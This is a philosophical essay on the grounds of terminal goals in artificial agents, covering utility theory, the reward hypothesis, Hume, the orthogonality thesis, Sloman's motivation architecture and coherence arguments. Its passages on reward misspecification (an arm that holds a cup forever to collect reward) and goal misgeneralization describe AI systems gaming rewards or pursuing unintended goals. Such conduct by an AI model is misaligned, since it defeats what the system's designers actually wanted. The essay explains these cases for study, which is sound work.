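# What Grounds Terminal Goals and Objective Functions in Artificial Agents

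## Terminal goals, utility and reward, and three questions about their grounds

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls terminal goals "final goals". Philosophers drew the distinction for human beings, and researchers in artificial intelligence now apply it to programs and robots, which may feel nothing and did not choose what they pursue. There is much less agreement about where a machine's terminal goals come from, why they count as its own, and whether it has any reason to pursue them.

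### A robot arm and a cup

A robot arm beside a sink has one job, to put a cup in a drying rack. It has a camera, a world model and a planner. The world model holds the arm's beliefs. It uses the current camera image and a proposed movement to predict what will come next. The planner searches for movements whose predicted results are close to a target. An engineer supplies the target, a photograph of the cup in the rack.

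Real robot arms work this way. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a paper from Meta, describes one that converts both the camera picture and the goal photograph into long lists of numbers, called features. Its planner generates random sequences of movements, runs each through the world model, and measures how far the predicted features are from those of the photograph. It then samples new sequences near the better ones and repeats the search. The arm makes only the first movement of the best sequence before it plans again. The planner in *RoboJEPA* (2026) still uses this procedure.

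On the simplest reading, the arm's terminal goal is the state the photograph shows. Closing the gripper and lifting the cup are instrumental goals. The planner selects them because the futures that contain them end in states closer to the one in the photograph. If the engineer supplies a photograph of an empty rack, the planner stops selecting them.

"For its own sake" is harder to define than it looks. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers giving his sister penicillin to save her life. He would not do it if saving her caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, so even her survival seems to depend on its consequences. He deals with this by keeping the two kinds of value apart, as some programming languages keep integers apart from decimal numbers. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and an outcome with the black hole in it gets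 a low one. An action has no utility, only an expected utility, which depends on the agent's beliefs about where the action leads:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Suppose a cup in the rack has utility 1, a cup left on the counter 0 and a broken cup −5. If lifting the cup by its handle gets it into the rack 95 times in 100, leaves it on the counter 4 times and breaks it once, the expected utility of lifting is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If pushing the cup gets it into the rack 80 times in 100, leaves it on the counter 10 times and breaks it 10 times, the expected utility of pushing is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The arm lifts the cup because lifting has the higher expected utility.

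The size of these numbers means nothing by itself. Multiplying every utility by ten and adding three would not change the arm's behavior. This is why Abel and Ho (2026) compare utilities to words in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. A utility of 4.3 has meaning only through the preferences it refers to, and a utility function can represent those preferences only if they obey certain axioms.

### Reward and the training objective

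A reward is a number that a training process or an environment returns after an action to change the agent's later behaviour. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the V-JEPA 2 arm needed over a million hours of internet video and 62 hours of unlabelled robot data, but no reward signal. An engineer who wanted a reward could derive one from the goal, as *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) describes, for example by setting it to 1 when the cup is in the rack and 0 otherwise.

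The reward hypothesis, a famous conjecture in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI that trains agents by reward), holds that everything we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by a goal. Abel and Ho report a proof that a reward which depends only on the present state cannot express every goal. Suppose, for example, that the engineer has two racks and does not mind which one the arm uses, provided that it uses the same one by day and by night. Left-left and right-right are then the only acceptable policies. Whatever reward is assigned to each rack at each time of day, these two policies together earn exactly as much as the two mixed ones, so they cannot both earn more than both mixed policies. A reward that also depended on the arm's previous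 choice would solve the problem.

A reward function can also reward means as if they were ends. Engineers often reward progress as well as results, because the agent then learns faster. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example of how badly this can go, which also fits the arm. The arm gets a reward of 0 for each step it waits for a dirty cup, −1 for each step it holds a cup over the rack, and a large reward for putting the cup in the rack, after which it waits again. Suppose the large reward is 20 and the average wait is 100 steps. An arm that does its job then earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step. Now suppose the engineer changes the reward for holding a cup over the rack to 1, since that is usually a good sign. Doing the job now earns about 0.21 a step, but holding the cup forever earns 1. The arm that maximises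 the new reward never lets go, and by the original reward it loses 1 a step, the worst result the example allows.

This can happen even when the engineer is careful, because many systems learn their reward from people's choices, and people choose with the future in mind. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but make the same choice to be healthy. They prove that when the common method of reward learning is applied to comparisons between single steps, it can produce a reward that matches the long-run value of each state and does not show which states Alice wanted for their own sake.

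The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers by adjusting a system's parameters. For a robot arm of the V-JEPA kind, this quantity does not involve cups, although the engineer wanted a cup in a rack. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes how training minimises the model's prediction error, and the planner afterwards minimises a separate quantity, the distance to the goal's features.

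Doing well on one of these three things does not guarantee doing well on the others. A model may predict a kitchen well and still lose details that matter for handling a cup. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, point out that training a model only to predict does not explicitly encourage it to keep the information needed for control. They added two terms to the training objective, one that makes the features informative about which action caused a change and one that ties them to physical position and motion. The planner succeeded more often on all four test tasks with both terms than with the first alone. The planner's number can also fail to match what the engineer wants. If the features are the same for a cup in the rack and a cup leaning just in front of it, the planner will score the two equally.

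A system trained by reward may also learn a goal that differs from the objective that trained it, even when the reward is correct. The standard demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which a video-game agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

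### Hume on belief and motive

Without the photograph, the arm's world model will still predict the result of any movement, but the planner will have no basis for preferring one result to another. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, made much the same claim about people in *Of the influencing motives of the will*. He argued that we learn by reasoning what is true and what causes what, but that neither discovery moves us if we are indifferent to the things concerned. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay his debt, but the arithmetic guides him only because he already wants to pay.

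Hume's second argument was that a passion, his word for any desire or emotion, cannot conflict with truth or reason because it does not represent anything, as a belief does, and so cannot be false. He accepted that it is therefore not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Reason can correct a desire only indirectly, by exposing a false belief on which it rests. For example, someone who wants a fruit for its taste will stop wanting it on learning that it tastes bad.

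If reasoning only passes motivation along from ends to means, the motivation has to start somewhere. Hume makes this point in *Concerning Moral Sentiment* with a series of questions. A man asked why he exercises will say that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he has no further answer. The arm's engineer, questioned in the same way, would explain the gripper by the lifting of the cup, and the lifting by the photograph, where the explanation stops.

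The regress shows only that some goals must not be instrumental, unless the chain of goals is infinite or circular. Hume also concluded that ultimate ends rest on sentiment and that asking for a reason beyond them is absurd. Someone who thinks that certain ends are worth pursuing in themselves can accept the regress and reject that conclusion, because a goal that serves no further goal may still have another kind of reason in its favour.

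### What "grounds" can mean

The grounds of the arm's goal can be causal, constitutive or justifying. Causal grounds are the events that led to the goal. The engineer took a photograph and loaded it into the planner, and training had already produced the model that made the photograph usable. Constitutive grounds are whatever makes the cup in the rack a goal of the arm rather than merely a wish of the engineer's. Justifying grounds are whatever gives the arm a reason to pursue the goal, if anything does.

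An answer to one of these questions need not answer the others. Suppose a disk fault, rather than an engineer, copies the photograph into the planner's memory. The goal's history is different, but the arm steers towards the rack exactly as before. Now suppose the engineer takes the photograph for the planner to use but saves it in a folder the planner never reads. Despite her intention, the arm has no such goal. Finally, suppose she loads a photograph of the cup in pieces on the floor. We know where this goal came from, and it guides the planner just as the old one did, but it would be strange to infer that the arm now has a reason to smash cups.

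The constitutive question causes the most trouble in practice. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that a thermostat sets no goals of its own, because a person outside it chooses the temperature. They do, however, attribute wants to corporations, and to AI systems whose behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not those systems are conscious. Philosophers and computer scientists at the University of Copenhagen go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), arguing that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system and is not an objective measure.

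*Subjective functions* (2025) describes an agent that selects its own reward function, alternating between picking a goal state and pursuing it. The agent picks goal states using a higher-level value function, and one can ask the same three questions about that function. Letting the agent choose therefore does not by itself settle whose goal it is.

### Feeling, emotion and motivation

Much of the dispute depends on words that people use loosely in everyday speech. A feeling is what a state is like for whoever is in it, such as the hurt of a burn. An emotion, such as fear, is a larger episode that usually combines a feeling with a view of the situation, changes in the body and an urge to act. Motivation is whatever moves an agent towards one option over another. An affective state, such as pleasure, pain, fear or hunger, is one that is good or bad for its subject. Philosophers disagree about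 whether the subject must feel it.

Hume uses the word "passion" for nearly all of this. He says that desire and aversion arise from the prospect of pleasure or pain, which suggests that a creature without feeling would want nothing. But in the same text he describes calm passions, such as the love of life and kindness to children, which are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling". People mistake them for reason because they are so quiet, and in a later work Hume says that what we popularly call reason is itself a general and calm passion. His argument about belief therefore requires some state other than belief that moves the agent, but it does not show that the agent must feel that state. The distance that the arm's planner minimises moves the arm, and there is no evidence that the arm feels anything.

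The vocabulary of AI research can cause the same confusion. Bostrom objects to calling a machine's instrumental goals "drives" because the word suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist; people file their tax returns without having a drive to do so. "Reward" suggests pleasure, although in reinforcement learning it is a number. Psychologists can test for a goal without asking about feeling. Abel and Ho describe experiments in which researchers move the water in a maze after a rat has learned where it is. If a rat with little training stops going to the old place, the researchers take this as evidence of a goal, whereas a rat that keeps going there may be acting from habit.

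### Five positions

The first position is that a terminal goal is a brute fact of an agent's design, and that more or less any goal can go with more or less any level of intelligence, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. The second is that a goal summarises an agent's choices. An agent whose choices are consistent enough behaves as if it maximised some utility function, and having the goal is nothing more than behaving this way. The third is that an agent's goals are whatever training or natural selection built into it, which may not be what anyone intended. The fourth is that an agent has goals of its own only if something matters to it, through feeling or through the needs of a body that it has to keep going. The fifth is that terminal goals are answerable to reason, so a sufficiently rational agent could discover that its goal was not worth pursuing and give it up.

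## Terminal goals as brute facts of an agent's design

On one view, every terminal goal exists because a mechanism in the agent makes it act towards some result, and the goal has no further ground in pleasure, bodily need or reason. Suppose an engineer sets a robot arm's goal with a photograph of a cup in a rack, then replaces it with a photograph of the cup upside down in the sink. The arm's planner uses the same search procedure as before, and its model of grippers and cups does not change. The new goal needs no more justification than the old one did.

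Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence does not determine what an agent wants, supports this view. So does a design by the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman, in which a machine forms motives without expecting to benefit from acting on them.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom claims that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any terminal goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent could have any amount of this skill and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser has since become the standard example.

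The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a complicated goal. An agent may not have a goal unless its decision-making uses that goal, which takes processing power. A photograph in a folder that the planner never reads does not meet this condition. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not remain intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that some logically possible combinations of goal and intelligence may be hard to build.

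Bostrom's defense of the thesis relies on a narrow definition of intelligence, which covers only abilities such as planning. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man may still be an excellent planner who, for example, books all his dental work for Tuesdays. Some people believe in objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them. Bostrom similarly replies that an agent could plan superbly and lack the faculty for grasping such facts. Leonard Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* explains that opponents of the thesis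 have to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain which terminal goals a system has.

Hume's claim that belief alone cannot motivate would support the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without forming them. A powerful system could also be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire.

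### Armstrong's arguments

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the thesis at greater length but concedes that, "taken literally", it is false. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay efficient, and it is hard to see how it could have become efficient in the first place. Other goals are too complex to use. An agent cannot function if it takes five planets' worth of material to describe its goal, or twenty years to check what the goal is. Armstrong excludes both kinds. He also drops the idea that intelligence and goals "freely vary", because it is hard to define, and asks only which agents could exist. Since an agent can always be made less intelligent, he only has to show that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

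Armstrong starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. In theory, no other agent does this better by more than a fixed constant. Any measurable goal can supply the reward signal, so the thesis holds for AIXI. No computer could run AIXI, however, so Armstrong imagines asking an agent like it to design a second agent, one that could exist in our world and would pursue some goal G. If the designer could succeed, the second agent is possible. Someone who denies the thesis must say that, for some G, this designer would fail, a highly motivated human society would fail even with a million years and huge resources, and neither reinforcement learning nor evolution could ever produce such an agent.

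As Armstrong acknowledges, these extravagant-sounding claims all follow from the claim that no efficient agent with goal G can exist, so an opponent who already believes that will accept them too. The argument still shifts the burden of proof, as Armstrong intended. In an online draft, also called *General purpose intelligence*, he wrote that the paper would succeed if it made people who expect a smart AI to work out the right morality argue for that view instead of assuming it.

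Armstrong suggests several ways to build machines that would fit the thesis, but he does not claim to have proved it for machines that people could actually build. If a machine has a separate utility function, its builders can replace that function. Many systems, including neural networks and human beings, have no such part. For these he relies on the fact that people's instrumental goals are far more varied than their terminal ones. A man with a gun to his head will file papers, solve equations or bomb villages to stay alive, and the gun does not make him less intelligent. A builder could create a similar threat inside one machine. The main system would be intelligent and want to survive, and a simple subroutine would measure progress towards a goal G and erase the main system if progress stopped.

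It is then unclear whose goal G would be. The intelligent part pursues G only as a means, but the machine as a whole would pass an informal test Armstrong uses, under which an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. Whether G is terminal or instrumental therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent.

Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable when applied to superintelligent machines, because the process that creates them might favour certain goals. Opponents may hold that all such machines would converge on a few goals, or make the more modest claim that some large categories of goals are out of reach. Armstrong answers that designers who want a machine with goal G will try to stop its goal from changing, so convergence requires them to fail even when they see the change coming. He admits that this argument is weaker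 against the more modest claim, which, if true, would be enough to refute the thesis.

His argument from Oracles is harder to reject. An Oracle is a superintelligent system that only answers questions about the world. If a machine of human-level intelligence with goal G were connected to an Oracle, it could ask what each available action would lead to and take the one that best achieves G. Together they would act as a superintelligent agent with that goal. An opponent must therefore claim that nobody could build an Oracle. But every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions, which takes the same skill, so the opponent must also claim that this skill works only for certain goals.

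### Weak and strong forms

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one because a strange goal might be possible but still handicap an agent. According to the weak form, making paperclips is a problem that an agent can solve, so some possible agent pursues it. According to the strong form, this agent also need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and its thinking involves no difficulty beyond working out how to make paperclips.

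The entry supports the strong form with a story about aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and we would remember to eat and do whatever else helped us make more. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way without the payment. The strong form would be false if, for example, such an agent needed a blind spot to keep from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and the blind spot made it worse at planning than someone who made them for money.

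Arbital accepts that the sheer number of possible minds supports only an "ultraweak" form of the orthogonality thesis. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and some of them surely want paperclips. But some of them surely also believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and nobody infers that such minds would be as capable as others. The better argument is that an agent uses its arithmetic, but not its ranking of outcomes, to predict the world. A robot that prefers broken cups to whole ones can still count them, whereas one that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will bring the wrong number of bolts to a job.

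In the comments on the Arbital entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects to readers who are 99 per cent confident of the thesis. He thinks unlimited agents are probably orthogonal, but he is not convinced that agents can pursue every goal equally efficiently. A large system may have to carry information about its goal into many of its parts, and a complex goal would then take slightly more work than a simple one. Systems that only spread their own influence might also have an advantage, because they could let their inner workings change freely under competition. Christiano thinks these effects are more likely to disadvantage systems that pursue human values than systems that make paperclips.

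He also estimates how much a small handicap would matter. Suppose two projects compete, and each one's productivity varies randomly by about a factor of two. If one is 5 per cent less productive on average, its chance of winning falls from 50 to about 48 per cent. A handicap this small does not affect the weak form, but it makes the strong form only approximately true.

### Possible goals and likely goals

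Neither form predicts which goals real machines will have. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the move from the claim that almost any pairing of goals and intelligence is possible to the claim that the two are statistically independent. If they were independent, and if goals compatible with human life were a tiny fraction of all goals, a disastrous goal would be almost certain. Bostrom and Armstrong argue that these pairings are possible, which has almost no bearing on how likely each one is. For example, a lock with a million possible combinations has a better than one-in-a-million chance of being set to its owner's birthday, because people often choose dates they remember.

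The essay reports two polls on how common the confusion was. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 instead took it as a claim about which combinations of the two are possible. The samples were tiny, and some respondents may have read "no relationship" as "no logical implication", so the polls show little more than that the word "orthogonal" is ambiguous.

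Intelligence and certain goals might go together in practice for several reasons. Most developers want machines whose goals suit people, and such machines may be no harder to build than others. Copying an evolved brain might be the easiest route to general intelligence, and the copy would probably have similar motives. It might also be very hard to model social behaviour without having some social motives. The essay does not claim that any of these is probable. Bostrom does make a claim about likelihood when he says that simple goals, such as making paperclips, would be easier to build into a machine than human values, but this is a separate engineering claim that the orthogonality thesis does not imply.

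*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, arguing that it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect evolved minds to have certain values, but a weaker reason to think that intelligence and values cannot be separated. The robot arm learned its world model from video without any reward, and its planner will accept a photograph of any arrangement of cups as a goal, although the arm is far from generally intelligent. Liu and colleagues' work on such models gives the objection some support, since it suggests that what an agent learns may depend on its having to act, but an arm that breaks cups needs much the same details as one that racks them.

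*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the thesis to mean that being very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that a system wants human welfare or the moral good, or that it is averse to power. Armstrong likewise thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that intelligence will not supply good goals by itself. To predict what a particular machine will want, one has to look at how its makers built it and what they intended.

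### Sloman's architecture-based motivation

The orthogonality thesis assumes that an agent can have a terminal goal and concerns what level of intelligence can accompany it. It does not explain how anything comes to be a motive. A common assumption is that an agent wants something only because it expects a reward, such as pleasure, or some other benefit. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, Sloman (2009) rejects this assumption and describes a mechanism that produces motives without any expected benefit.

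A hypothetical playroom robot illustrates the mechanism. The robot sees a child knock over a tower of blocks, and its perceptual system stores this event as a belief. A copying mechanism then puts the same description into a separate store, which holds the robot's desires. As a belief, the description records something that happened and is mistaken if nothing fell, but as a desire it specifies something to bring about. If the child rebuilds the tower, an intention-former selects this desire from those in the store, a planner works out how to make the tower fall, and the robot rolls across the room and pushes it.

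No step uses a reward or expected benefit. The copying mechanism does not check whether the robot would enjoy the event or gain from it, and might even choose events at random. The intention-former could take the newest desire. The planner can work out how to knock over a tower without calculating what the robot would gain. No step requires a feeling either, and Sloman elsewhere criticises the neurologist Antonio Damasio's case that intelligence needs emotion.

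For Sloman, a motive is whatever plays this role in the agent, wherever the mechanism came from. An engineer might have installed the copying mechanism, or the robot might have learned it. In an animal, natural selection might have favoured it because young animals that copy what they have just seen pick up useful skills. That benefit would explain why the animal has the mechanism, but the animal would not need to know about the benefit or want it. For example, a young animal that copied its mother's way of opening a nut would want the nut open without wanting its genes to survive.

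Hume's chain of motives ended at the hatred of pain, but the robot's can end without reaching pleasure or pain. The robot wants the tower to fall because the copying mechanism put that description among its desires. This is a cause, not a further desire. The mechanism needs no motive for copying, much as a mind that reasons must start with some rules that simply operate.

An observer could still assign a utility of 1 to the fallen tower and 0 to every other outcome, and describe the robot as maximising expected utility. This description might predict the robot's behaviour quite well as long as that desire controlled it. But no part of the robot would contain or use these numbers.

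### Planning, competition and suppression

Defining a motive by its role may make the definition too easy to satisfy. A programmer can write two lists, label them "beliefs" and "desires", and add an instruction that copies lines from one to the other. This program clearly doesn't want anything. The labels only help the programmer, and the program would run identically if they read "apples" and "pears".

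Sloman answers that copying produces a motive only if other parts of the system use the copy as a motive. The system has to plan, because a desire for the tower to fall does not fix any particular movement. The robot goes around a chair that is in the way, and if the tower is too heavy to push, it may pull out a block at the bottom. A knee-jerk reflex, by contrast, produces the same kick whether or not kicking is useful. The system also has to choose between motives. If the robot wants to recharge its battery as well and cannot do both at once, the desire to topple the tower can stay in the store, suppressed, until the battery is full. No plan or choice in the two-list program depends on what it copies, so its copying does not produce a motive.

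This condition is stricter than Armstrong's test. A thermostat passes Armstrong's test because it brings a room to the same temperature from many starting points, but it neither plans nor chooses between motives. The robot arm is harder to classify. It plans, and it finds new movements when the cup is somewhere unexpected, but it has only one target at a time, so racking the cup never has to compete with another goal or be postponed for one. One could say the arm has a very simple motive, or only some of the ingredients of one. Sloman's account seems to allow degrees here, and I see no harm in that, since people talk about the motives of insects in the same way.

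The answer explains how a robot with motives differs from a copying program. But someone who thinks that an agent has goals only if something matters to it could accept every detail of the design and still object that the robot's desires are just entries in a store, however strongly they compete. Adding more planning or more competing desires would not meet this objection, because it is about what a motive is.

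### Causes, roles and reasons

The brute-fact view is mainly an answer to the constitutive question. The falling tower is the robot's goal because the description of it guides the robot's planning and competes with its other motives. Each goal can also have a causal explanation, such as an engineer, natural selection or a disk fault, but on this view the cause doesn't matter to whether the agent has the goal. Two robots with the same mechanism have the same goal, even if a company designed one and an accident produced the other.

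People who hold this view think it makes no sense to ask what justifies a terminal goal. They accept that the robot may have a good reason to go around the chair, since that helps it reach the tower, but they think nothing further could make the tower's fall worth wanting or not worth wanting.

The orthogonality thesis does not establish this last claim. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a later version of the Arbital entry, says that the thesis describes which agents can exist and leaves open what anyone ought to do. A paperclip maximiser calculates how many paperclips each action would produce, but not whether paperclips are worth making. Its behaviour therefore doesn't show that its goal is as well justified as ours, just as a pocket calculator's inability to answer ethical questions doesn't show that they have no answers. Sloman's robot doesn't show this either. Showing that the question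 of justification is empty requires a further premise, such as Hume's conclusion that it is absurd to ask for a reason beyond our ultimate ends.

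## Goals as summaries of consistent choice

An observer could summarize the choices of Sloman's playroom robot in a utility function without looking inside the robot. On one view of terminal goals, having a goal just means making choices that fit such a summary. The utility function then describes the robot's preferences but doesn't cause them.

Decision theory is the study of rational choice. Its orthodox view treats preferences between acts with uncertain outcomes as more fundamental than numerical utilities, according to Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*. Many economists define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat it as a judgement that explains the choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. The view that a goal is only a pattern of choice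 depends on the economists' definition. On the philosophers' definition, a utility function summarises a set of judgements, so we must first ask whether a robot makes judgements.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences a utility function can summarise. Their theorem is about lotteries, which yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Write A ≽ B if the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B if it strictly prefers A, and A ∼ B if it is indifferent. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The theorem has four axioms, here in the form used by Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*:

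- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same thing into both options does not change which one the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some p for which pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the option in the middle.

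An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point, so a × u + b fits the agent equally well for any positive a and any b.

Suppose a robot arm's best outcome is a cup in the rack, its worst is a broken cup, and a cup left on the counter comes in between. We set the utility of the rack at 1 and of the broken cup at 0. To find the utility of the counter, we give the arm a choice between leaving the cup there and taking a gamble that racks it with probability p and breaks it otherwise. At p = 0.9 the arm gambles, and at p = 0.5 it leaves the cup alone. Suppose it is indifferent at 0.7. Then:

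u(counter) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

We can use this number to predict choices nobody has observed yet. If the only movement available puts the cup in the rack six times in ten and breaks it the other four, the movement's expected utility is 0.6, so the arm will leave the cup on the counter.

The arm in the penicillin discussion had utilities of 1 for the rack, 0 for the counter and −5 for a broken cup. Adding 5 to each and dividing by 6 gives 1, 5/6 and 0, which represent the same preferences. The earlier arm is more cautious than the new one, since it needs a 5/6 chance of success rather than 0.7 before it will gamble. But these utilities can't be used to compare how much the two arms want a racked cup, because the two scales have no common unit.

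Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved that preferences satisfying a longer list of axioms determine the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities. For example, someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than if it lands tails presumably thinks heads is more likely. If Savage's axioms hold, an observer can therefore represent both the agent's beliefs and its goals using its preferences alone.

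People do not always satisfy the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of a famous case devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Removing the $2,400 prize from the same 66 tickets in both options leaves a choice between a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the $2,500. Their switch violates Independence, because both options changed in the same way. They may have a sensible reason, such as not wanting to end up with nothing when they could have had a sure thing, but no utility function over amounts of money fits both choices.

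Continuity is also more plausible than it first looks. Many people would say they'd refuse any gamble that offered $10 but carried some chance of death, but the same people would accept such a gamble by crossing a street to pick up a $10 note.

### Cyclic preferences and money pumps

An agent that violates an axiom can waste resources. Suppose the arm prefers the rack to the shelf, the shelf to the drawer, and the drawer to the rack. It also prefers to save battery charge, but it will use one unit to move a cup somewhere it likes better. If the cup starts in the rack, the arm moves it to the drawer, then to the shelf, then back to the rack, using three units to return the cup to where it began. After 33 rounds it has used 99 units. No utility function fits these preferences, because the rack would need a higher utility than the shelf, the shelf than the drawer, and the drawer than the rack.

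Philosophers call this a money pump because in the usual version a trader collects the payments. An agent that looks ahead can avoid the simple version, as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose the arm knows that it will have only three chances to move the cup, first to the drawer, then to the shelf, then to the rack. It can see that if it moves the cup to the shelf, it will then spend another unit to return it to the rack. The cup would end up in the rack with three units spent, which is worse than leaving it in the drawer, so the arm stops after moving the cup to the drawer.

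Gustafsson describes another pump that works even on agents with foresight. At the start, the arm can pay one unit to lock the cup in the rack. If it refuses, it can lock the cup on the shelf for free. If it refuses that too, it can either lock the cup in the drawer or leave it in the rack, both for free. The arm reasons backwards from the last step, where it would choose the drawer over the rack. That makes the second step a choice between the shelf and the drawer, and it would choose the shelf. The first step is therefore a choice between the shelf for free and the rack for one unit, and the arm pays for the rack. It could have kept the cup there for free by refusing every offer.

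This is a strong argument against cyclic preferences, provided the agent cares about what it loses. But an agent can avoid cycles and still fall well short of having a utility function.

### Thornley on incomplete preferences

AI researchers have often argued, citing "coherence theorems", that a sufficiently advanced agent will act as if it maximised expected utility, because otherwise it would follow dominated strategies. A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off than some alternative in at least one respect it cares about, and better off in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* that no theorem shows that agents must act this way to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern bets that are certain to lose money, but they constrain only an agent's degrees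 of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley's main target is Completeness. Suppose someone has no strict preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make them prefer it. If the dollar makes no difference, they have what he calls a preferential gap, where they neither prefer one option nor like the two equally. An expected-utility maximiser cannot have such a gap, because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or unequal. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that people have incomplete preferences all the time.

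An agent whose preferences are only dispositions to choose can still have incomplete preferences, even though it has to choose something. An observer can detect a gap from the agent's choices using Thornley's dollar test. An agent with a gap between the egg and the album may pick either one, and a small improvement to either does not determine which it picks.

Thornley argues that an agent with a gap can avoid exploitation by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Without this policy, a trader could swap the owner's egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against the owner's preferences, but together they cost a dollar. An owner who follows the policy refuses the second swap. Refusing doesn't go against their preferences, because they don't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album. Thornley proves that the policy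 never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

Thornley and a critic debated at length in the comments whether there are no coherence theorems. The critic offered a short proof that if an agent's prices for switching between situations can't be money-pumped, there are no cycles in what it will pay for. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out cycles does not supply a utility function. The critic agreed that no theorem met Thornley's definition, which allows no assumption except that the agent avoids dominated strategies, but found the definition odd because most theorems have other assumptions. Both agreed that coherence alone does not show that an AI will have goals. They still disagreed, mostly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake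 or merely left an assumption unstated.

Gustafsson's book contains a more serious challenge, a pump designed to force an agent with a preferential gap to lose money. Suppose you have the egg and know you will get four offers in turn. The game ends when you accept one. You can keep the egg and pay $1, keep the egg and pay $2, swap the egg for the album, or swap it for the album and pay $1. If you refuse them all, you keep the egg for free. Gustafsson assumes you will not give up a certain outcome for a course that might turn out worse and cannot turn out better.

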